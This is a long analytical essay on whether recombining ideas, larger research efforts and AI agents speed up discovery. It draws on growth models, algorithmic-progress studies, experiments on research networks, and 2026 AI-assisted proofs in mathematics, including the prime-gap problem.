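Jones is more optimistic. In his model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because the number of researchers does, and the best recipe therefore improves exponentially too. In earlier work, Samuel Kortum got exponential growth only by assuming a Pareto distribution, whose fat tail makes very good ideas much less rare. Jones shows that combining ideas makes this assumption unnecessary. With both a Pareto tail and combinatorial growth, progress would be faster than exponential.

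| Recipes tested | Best recipe, exponential tail | Best recipe, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| Grow exponentially (N rises steadily) | Linear progress | Exponential progress |
| Grow combinatorially (N rises exponentially) | Exponential progress | Faster than exponential |

The rows matter as much as the columns. In Jones's setup, researchers learn the quality of every recipe in the cookbook. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that this assumes researchers can sort through the possibilities without using any resources and need them only to develop the promising ones. If each test takes money or computing time, a field whose budget grows exponentially stays in the top row. With a thin tail, its progress is then linear even though its effort grows exponentially. This is the history Chollet describes, and it has the same form as Nesov's rule that capability rises with the logarithm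 of resources.

A machine that screens candidates with little effort doesn't by itself keep progress accelerating. If an AI system lets a laboratory screen a thousand times as many recipes as before, the expected best under the exponential distribution rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9, about as much as ten extra ingredients would bring. That may be a very large gain, but it happens only once. For the pace to keep rising, the number of screened candidates has to grow faster than exponentially.

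Jones's evidence for thin tails comes from patents and publications. With a Pareto tail, each new record beats the old one by a good margin on average, so a constant flow of valuable ideas is enough for steady growth. Improvements are smaller if the tail is thin, so the flow has to keep rising. Jones reports that annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. But Chollet's complaint that papers and patents mostly measure the number of people in science applies to this evidence too.

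There is better evidence that inventors do recombine ideas. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas finding that about half of US patents in the nineteenth century combined known technologies in a new way, compared with more than three-quarters recently. More than 80% of technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. But if progress follows the number of ingredients, people have to keep adding new ones as well as recombining those they have. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination might even crowd out fundamentally new ideas and slow progress.

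### Where the transformer came from

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is the obvious test case in AI for recombining ideas. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, building it mostly from parts that were already in use.

Before then, the standard choice for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. It reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a translation system, which let it draw on any word of the source sentence instead of relying on one compressed summary. By 2016 other researchers were using self-attention, which relates the words of a single text to one another. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer so that very deep networks can still learn, came from image recognition in 2015.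 Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, followed in 2016.

Vaswani and colleagues combined these, ran several attention operations side by side, and rescaled them to keep training stable. They also removed running memory from the design, so during training it can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

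This supports the recombination argument up to a point. Several of the transformer's parts were less than three years old, they came from different areas of the field, and a small team could learn about them from published papers. But the decisive step was arguably removing recurrence, which a count of possible pairs doesn't capture. The transformer is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Nobody has counted the combinations that researchers tried and dropped in those years, so this case provides no estimate of the hit rate, on which Weitzman's model depends.

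### Many combinations or a few large changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, come closer to measuring it. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced that reduction.

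Researchers took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the improvement was 7.9-fold when they tested the changes in combination.

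If good ideas reinforced one another, the tweaks' combined gain should have exceeded the product of their individual gains. It fell well short, presumably because several of the tweaks fix the same problem. Small improvements can still add up. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, programmers cut the time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations. But the average speedup was about 14% per innovation, which is steady accumulation rather than explosive progress.

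The large gains came from two changes whose value grows with scale. The first was the move from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, the advantage is about 77-fold. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. The second change was the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data and gave a further 3.7-fold gain.

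Together with the smaller tweaks, this accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two large changes supplied 88% of the gain, with 72% coming from the transformer alone. One of the two was a new combination of ideas, and the other corrected a measurement.

The figures are less certain than they look. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 come from extending the fitted curves to computing budgets many thousands of times larger. The LSTM curve is the least certain part, because few people have tuned LSTMs at scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two curves by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their total also falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small inventions might explain. Even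 if small inventions explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for 72% of the whole on a logarithmic scale. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It cites another estimate that those models are equivalent to about a tenfold gain in compute.

In Jones's terms, such lopsided results suggest a fat tail, where a rare combination is worth far more than the rest. A fat tail is the case most favourable to recombination, but the transformer is only one example, which is very weak evidence for the shape of a distribution. For progress to accelerate, discoveries as valuable as the transformer would also have to come increasingly often, and two or three in a decade are too few to show a trend.

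Trends in algorithmic progress are also harder to extend if the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In that case, part of what looks like a stream of new ideas is the growing benefit of one old idea as companies buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but show no improvement when measured against a plain transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is.

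*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and shows what it could mean if AI systems took over algorithm research. The usual assumption is that capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T, so C = A·T. If algorithms work only at sufficient scale, an extreme version would be

C = min(A, T)·T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. If automated researchers then suddenly raise A to 1,000, the usual formula predicts ten times the capability, while the second formula predicts no change until compute grows. However, the paper cautions that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because compute was growing, which made those algorithms worth looking for. If compute stalled, they might look for a different kind.

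Scale also makes good combinations harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention whose value grows with compute may look modest in a small experiment, and could even make a small model worse. A laboratory that uses thousands of AI agents to test combinations on small models would mostly find tweaks that give less than a twofold improvement, and might discard an invention as important as the transformer. Testing each candidate at full scale would avoid that mistake, but would use up the computing power that already limits the search.

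## The case that hard problems still take long

If useful combinations of ideas are rare and each test uses money or computing time, a field may need more and more researchers just to keep its pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how many more are needed. Their result is the best evidence that hard problems take a long time however much effort goes into them, though it supports only part of that view.

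### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues start from a formula that many models of economic growth share:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. That number is estimated as research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, so it also reflects spending on equipment.

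Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years. The pace stayed nearly constant for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves every ten years, so the chip industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace.

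Bloom and colleagues found much the same pattern in crop yields, new drugs and the treatment of cancer and heart disease. Research productivity across the US economy has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up study with similar results outside the US.

Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls. Chip density kept doubling because companies added researchers about as fast as each one's contribution to the growth rate shrank. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) makes the same point about the wider economy, where the number of researchers has grown by multiples while productivity growth has risen and fallen only slightly.

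Even the decline in research productivity depends on the choice of scale. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the norm. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. By that measure, ideas have become much easier to find, because even with 18 times as many researchers, each would add nearly two million times as much density as before.

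The growth-rate measure is still the useful one for a forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because it shows how much more effort each doubling takes. Like Nesov's formula, it implies that the line for AI stays straight only while effort keeps growing. It doesn't imply that the line will flatten soon, since AI companies have been multiplying their computing power every year, whereas chip research grew by about 7% a year, and AI agents may now add to the workforce.

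### The burden of knowledge

Part of the decline may come from the burden of knowledge that Agrawal and colleagues built into their model. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that inventors respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Both reduce what one person can do alone, so inventors rely more on teams. Data on individual inventors were consistent with all six predictions Jones derived from his model.

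The most successful people also start later. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found that the average age at which Nobel prizewinners and great inventors did their notable work rose by six years over the twentieth century. They didn't make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age, so their productive careers got shorter. The loss is even larger if people's raw ability peaks when they are young.

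The burden of knowledge is the part of the slowdown that AI is most likely to relieve. A company trains a model once and then copies it, so new copies don't need 25 years of education, and the same model can know several specialities. But Bloom and colleagues' measure doesn't separate the burden of knowledge from other causes of falling research productivity. If it were the only cause, AI might remove most of the problem. The other kinds of friction that Chollet described, such as more expensive experiments, may matter too, and broad knowledge doesn't remove those.

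### Adoption, reliability and feedback

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and widespread adoption. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, just as factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they benefited from electric motors. In areas such as medicine, a tool also has to prove safe in use before people can rely on it. Developers learn from its failures there, and extra computing power doesn't make that feedback arrive much sooner.

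This is a good argument about milestones far from the laboratory, such as a machine that does nearly all paid work. It applies less to how fast AI companies can improve their own models, since they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt anything. That speed depends mainly on how much of AI research itself relies on slow feedback.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was roughly a decade away. AGI means a machine about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. One of his reasons was how long it takes to make a system reliable. He pointed out that impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars came many years before dependable products. He describes a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as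 much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

METR's curve has the same property. Rearranging its formula gives the length of task, t, that a model completes with probability p:

t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

If a model's 50% horizon, h, is 12 hours and β is set to 1 for simplicity, its horizon is 80 minutes at 90% reliability, about 7 minutes at 99% and 43 seconds at 99.9%. Each extra nine of reliability shortens the horizon roughly tenfold. If horizons double every four months, they grow tenfold in about 13 months, so each extra nine takes about that long for tasks of a given length.

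On these assumptions, if a model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, its successors will succeed at 99% of them a little over two years later. The need for reliability alone therefore explains a delay of a few years, not a decade, unless the trend slows or the formula fails at high success rates, where it is hardest to test. Karpathy had other reasons for his date, including that AI agents don't keep learning from their work as an employee does.

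Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued that reasoning models improve most in mathematics and programming. Software can check the answers in those fields, and developers can generate as much practice material as they like. Most other work cannot be checked automatically, so Marcus treats success in those two fields as weak evidence of general ability.

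### Agents on unpublished research questions

Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped test whether AI agents can do AI research when no automatic check exists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it was built on.

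An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and the open web to write a publishable paper on each question. The original authors then graded its work.

The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers had to fix. They searched the literature, got crashing machines working again and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction about this, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

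But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable hypotheses that resembled the ones the authors had started with, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five hours.

Each agent could also ask an AI reviewer to judge its drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, it failed in much the same way but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

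Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is close. Nobody gave a skilled person the same six days and $3,000 for comparison, and the original authors had needed months. The missing comparison matters less than it might seem, because the agents stopped with resources left over, and the graders objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and data, not to how few experiments they ran.

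The age of the models is a bigger problem. Anthropic had limited how well its stronger model, Fable 5, could do frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it properly. OpenAI began training a much more capable model less than three weeks after the date on their paper. Their result is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but a poor basis for predicting what agents will fail at a year later.

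### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics went very differently in the same year. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Because of the corrections, the two scores don't come from exactly the same test, but that can't explain a gap that large.

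Unlike those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem had no known answer. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is one of the versions of the problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute set out when it offered a million dollars for a solution.

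About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem in parallel and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 100 years of agent time in less than four days. Parallel work greatly shortened the wait in this case, but how far it can do so in other fields is a separate question.

OpenAI's system took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that the code ran as expected and that mathematicians broadly agreed the proof was correct.

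In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups, or about 6% of the problems attempted. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

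The evidence that these results are correct is less complete. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

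On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof.

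Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to check by reading. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, a shared mathematical library, where experts had already vetted the wording. This last check rules out the possibility that the proof is valid but proves the wrong theorem, which remained open for OpenAI's October results.

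IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute had not yet decided in early December whether to award its prize. The delay is little reason to doubt the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers an award, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2026).

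Alpöge announced another result the same day, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They claim that a fluid can break down with no outside force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that its authors hadn't yet released, so it is much less secure than the Riemann proof.

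### Whether these were the right kind of hard problem

These results refute the general claim that hard problems take long. Before 2026, almost any list of hard problems would have included the Riemann hypothesis. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. People mean much the same thing when they say that a breakthrough can't be hurried.

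AI may have saved less time than the age of the problems suggests, though. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were already getting close, with help from AI tools. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 900-page draft, without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If it holds up, one person reached the same result at about the same time.

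People also made some of the most important choices. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". OpenAI's staff picked Navier–Stokes after their agents solved a related problem, and they used another AI system to pass the best insights between groups of agents. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly at this sort of judgment about direction. But most of the October results came from one fixed procedure, so close human steering wasn't always necessary.

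OpenAI's model produced no result for roughly 3,600 problems, but this is weak evidence that most hard problems are still out of reach. A few hours of computing is a tiny effort compared with OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, and mathematicians would be astonished by a colleague who solved 6% of the open problems they were given.

The better objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean rejects every one that contains a gap, without a referee or a laboratory. In Weitzman's model, this means that testing a combination takes very little effort, so the limit he expected takes much longer to take effect. A new drug, by contrast, has to go through a trial, and cells and patients don't respond faster when the researcher is a machine. In mathematics the question is also given in advance, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had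 to decide which hypotheses were worth testing and what evidence would settle them.

Critics drew this distinction in advance, so they are not just redefining "hard" to exclude whatever AI has just done. Marcus had argued that automatic checking explains why reasoning models do so well at mathematics, and Karpathy wrote in 2025 that AI would most easily automate whatever people can verify. Their position is still defensible, but only as a claim about problems that are hard to check or slow to test. Forecasters can now infer very little from how long people have been stuck on a problem.

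Understanding a proof can also take people a long time, and Lean doesn't remove that delay. NPR quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand his own proof. People can't easily combine ideas they don't understand, so these proofs may add to human mathematics slowly. AI agents may not face the same delay. As a starting point for Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave its agents their own solution to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and they built on it within days.

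AI research falls somewhere between proving a theorem and running a drug trial. A program can measure whether a change makes a small language model train faster, and Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at that kind of task. A program can't as easily judge whether a research question is worth asking. The AI reviewers in their study rejected the bad papers, which suggests that developers might be able to train agents on such judgments, but the reviewers never saw a good paper, so they may reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on measures that a computer can score.

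## Whether better-connected researchers find more: experiments and cases

The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gave up on reasonable hypotheses too early. Groups of people can make the same mistake, and links between members can make it more likely. When one member finds something that works fairly well, the others hear about it and switch to it. That saves them from repeating each other's failures, but they also abandon whatever else they were trying.

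Connecting researchers spreads good results but also makes them search in the same place. Better-connected researchers will make breakthroughs sooner only where the benefit of sharing results outweighs the harm of a narrower search.

### Simulations in which fewer links win

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, by Lazer and Friedman, and the journal article that followed it in 2007 simulate a group of agents working on one problem. The 2007 version has 100 agents, and each solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible solutions. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so a change that improves one solution can make another worse. In each round, an agent copies the best of its neighbours' solutions if that solution is better than its own. Otherwise, the agent flips one of its own choices and keeps the change if it helps.

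Fully connected agents do better early on, but agents arranged in a line find better solutions in the long run. When agents can all see each other, they soon adopt the best solution found so far, and they all get stuck once no single flip improves it. In a line, agents see only their neighbors, so a good solution takes many rounds to spread. Agents further along keep improving their own solutions in the meantime, and some of them find a better one.

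This depends on the problem being complicated. If the 20 choices don't affect each other, every series of improvements leads to the same best solution, and fast copying does no harm. It also depends on how the agents use their links. In Lazer and Friedman's model, they can use them only to copy solutions that someone in the group has already found.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) uses a similar model with 16 agents, but lets them collaborate through their links as well as copy. Each agent has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some distant solutions that the others miss. An agent collaborates by, in effect, asking its neighbours what they would try in its position. The line did better than the fully connected network when agents mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. On a complicated problem, the best solution found by agents who only copied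 was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone.

Copying did raise the average member's result, because everyone could use the best member's solution. For research, the best result usually matters more than the average, as in Jones's model of recipes. But other researchers have to learn about the best result before they can build on it, and Akçakır and colleagues found that a little copying was enough for this. Well-connected groups could get both advantages by collaborating first and copying later.

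### Communities that settle too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist tries whichever method looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and their neighbours'. The danger is that everyone stops trying the new method, after which nobody learns anything more about it.

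To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, and ten scientists each try the new one ten times. Each has about a 17% chance of seeing it succeed in fewer than half of their trials. If they don't communicate, one or two will probably give up on the better method, but it is almost impossible that all ten will. If they pool all 100 trials, the chance of a misleading result drops to about 2%. But if that happens, all ten give up at once, and nobody is left to produce the evidence that would correct them.

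In Zollman's simulations, scientists in a ring, each linked to two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all saw each other's results, but they took longer. In a 2010 paper, he found that strong initial opinions could provide the same benefit as fewer links, because some scientists keep testing the unpopular method for a while even when everyone shares their results. Combining strong opinions with few links is harmful, because the community may take far too long to agree.

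Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later showed that having fewer links helps only when the two methods are nearly equally good, the community is small and each round produces few results. Otherwise, pooled evidence is rarely misleading, so more communication is better. Zollman's result is best read as applying to small fields with noisy experiments.

### Experiments with people

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested the trade-off on a task that requires recombination. The study put 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. The students started with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which allows 56 combinations. They had 72 tries each, and their pay depended on their total score.

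Two of the 56 combinations gave the player a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Better combinations using A1 led to A2 and then A3, and the B path worked the same way. The player needed both A3 and B3 to get further.

In half of the groups, everyone saw all five other players' combinations and scores after each try. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 tries each player saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns spending three tries with another pair.

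| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they had found their best solution by try 35. Players took up a new ingredient within two tries of its discovery almost 70% of the time, so the whole group soon followed one path. By then, starting again on the other path meant lower scores for a while, which players were unwilling to accept. All seven partly connected groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them.

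Twelve groups per arrangement is a small sample, but if the arrangements were equally good, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur only about once in 200 experiments. A bigger limitation is that the game is designed to reward diversity, since nobody can progress without both paths. Players could also copy a discovery perfectly from a screen. Derex and Boyd note that small isolated groups in the real world are more likely to lose skills, so an intermediate level of connection is probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd reached the same conclusion about populations in *Divide and conquer* (2018).

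Isolation didn't always help either. It gives researchers the chance to try different approaches, but they may still choose the same one. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but converged on one after making contact.

### Why Mason and Watts found the opposite

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published the best-known contrary result in 2012. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people, connected in one of eight networks, searched a map for the most valuable spot. The map had many local peaks, which should have favoured slow communication, yet groups in the networks that spread information fastest did better.

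Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. On a map, a player can jump from any spot to any other, so one lucky guess can free the whole group from a poor peak. In the remedy game, no single guess can produce A4 for a player who hasn't already worked through both paths. Most technology resembles the remedy game in that later inventions depend on earlier ones. Mason and Watts's game is closer to tuning a design whose parts are already fixed.

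How people learn from one another may also matter. In the simulations in Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), either well-connected or less connected networks could do better, depending on whom the agents copied. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members adopt the most common solution, and less connected networks do better when they copy the most successful member. Adopting the most common solution slows convergence, because several people must adopt a solution before it spreads.

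Akçakır and colleagues suggest instead that Lazer and Friedman's agents copied, while Mason and Watts's players also got something like collaboration from their links. This explanation fits less well, because the players could see only where their neighbours had searched and how much those neighbours had earned. They could use that information to decide where to look next, but they couldn't ask a neighbour for a suggestion.

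Of these explanations, the one about the type of task is the most useful for judging research, and other studies partly support it. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that teams with more interaction were better at refining their work and teams with less were better at innovating, though it describes these effects, measured across 34 tasks, as modest. But *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions among data scientists, and in every one the less efficient network had both the better top solution and the better average. Data science is mostly refinement, so if more interaction helps with refinement, the efficient networks should have won at least some of the competitions.

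### The gap between primes, 2013–2014

The search for a bound on the gaps between prime numbers has gone on for years, whereas laboratory games last minutes. A lone outsider, an open online collaboration and, recently, AI companies have taken part in it.

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Before 2013, nobody could prove this for any fixed distance, however large. The successful proofs all start from a set of k shifts, h₁ to hₖ, such as 0, 2 and 6. The set must not rule itself out, as 0, 2 and 4 do because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. The mathematician then looks for weights w(n), none of them negative, for which

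Σ w(n)·(number of primes among n + h₁, …, n + hₖ, minus 1) > 0

If every n gave at most one prime, no term in this sum could be positive. So if the sum is positive, some n gives at least two primes, which differ by at most hₖ − h₁. If the proof works for arbitrarily large n, this bound holds for infinitely many prime gaps. Using more shifts makes the inequality easier to prove but spreads the primes over a wider range, so most of the progress has come from proving it with a smaller k.

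Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım got very close with this approach in 2005, but they needed a stronger estimate of how evenly primes are spread among remainders. According to *Primes in intervals of bounded length* (2014), most of the experts then tried to prove one and failed. Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, succeeded alone. In May 2013 he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million (Green, *Bounded gaps between primes*, 2014).

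Zhang worked alone, but he used other people's results. *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014) reports that on 3 July 2012 he thought of a crucial step, which was to use a smoothed version of the 2005 method. More than six years earlier, other mathematicians had posted that version online, where any expert could read it.

Improvements followed almost at once. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes how tightening one crude estimate cut the bound to 63,374,611, and how an equally easy change by Trudgian cut it to 59,874,594 a week later. Working alone, Pintz (2013) lowered the bound to 2,530,338 in *A note on bounded gaps between primes*.

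Meanwhile, Terence Tao led an open collaboration called Polymath8. Timothy Gowers had started the first Polymath project on his blog in 2009, when volunteers found a new proof of a difficult theorem in six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments. The gap problem suited open collaboration because people could work on its parts separately. One person could look for a tighter set of shifts while another improved the weights or the estimates about remainders, and anyone could combine the best version of each part. By the end of its first phase, Polymath8 had reduced the bound to 4,680.

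As the group was finishing its paper, James Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher, announced a bound of 600. His change to the weights avoided much of Zhang's most difficult material, and Green calls the resulting proof much simpler. It was also close in spirit to Goldston and Yıldırım's first attempt, which came before their successful method. Polymath took up the new approach and, after about eight months of intense work, had lowered the bound to 246 by mid-2014.

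| Date | Who | Shifts needed (k) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| June 2013 | Pintz | 181,000 | 2,530,338 |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath, first phase | 632 | 4,680 |
| Late 2013 | Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| 2014 | Polymath, second phase | 50 | 246 |

### What the network did and what individuals did

On a logarithmic scale, 77% of the reduction from 70 million to 246 came before Maynard's paper, 16% came with it and 7% came afterwards. These figures overstate the network's role in the progress, because Pintz's bound shows that one expert could have got part of the way. The scale also can't measure Zhang's own contribution, because he went from no bound to a finite one.

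The scale also understates Maynard's contribution. His proof was shorter, and *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014) acknowledges that his method also gave the first finite bounds on runs of three or more primes. Individuals made both changes in method, and the network was extremely good at getting the strongest possible results from a method once somebody had found it. This resembles Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne's distinction between innovating and refining.

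Tao reached the same approach independently and at the same time, while he was leading Polymath, so Maynard's success doesn't show that he needed isolation. The best-connected person in the field was apparently no worse placed to find the new route than someone outside the project. The case also can't show what would have happened without the open collaboration, since the experts who took part would presumably have worked on the problem anyway, more slowly and with more duplication.

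### The same problem in 2026

The bound stayed at 246 for twelve years. Polymath knew that Zhang's estimates about remainders were stronger than the older ones Maynard had used but applied to fewer cases. The added strength outweighed the narrower coverage for runs of three or more primes but not for pairs, so the 246 proof didn't use Zhang's estimates.

In August 2026, Stadlmann combined the two in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Her weights use the older estimates wherever those suffice and Zhang's type beyond that, so she needs only 49 shifts instead of 50, which lowers the bound to 240. This is the smallest improvement possible, but she reached it with a much smaller calculation than Polymath's, and she expected the method to go further with more time and computing power. Her approach closely resembles the remedy game, in which players could go further only by joining results from two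 separate paths. Besides noticing that the two types of estimate could be combined, she had to prove new versions of them that worked for the combination.

Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that she had worked on the problem for about two years and published when she did partly because of rumours that OpenAI was studying a similar one. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, describes her result as free of AI.

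Within three days, the company Axiom Math had built her ideas into its automated proving system and announced 212. Anthropic announced 188 right afterwards, and OpenAI announced 186 within about a day. In Han Yangmei's interview *Twin prime gap cut to 186* (2026), Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher behind the 186 result, says he began on 15 August with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. It first reached 240, then moved fairly quickly to 188 and took longest over the final step to 186. If his account is right, the model had reached 240 before Stadlmann published.

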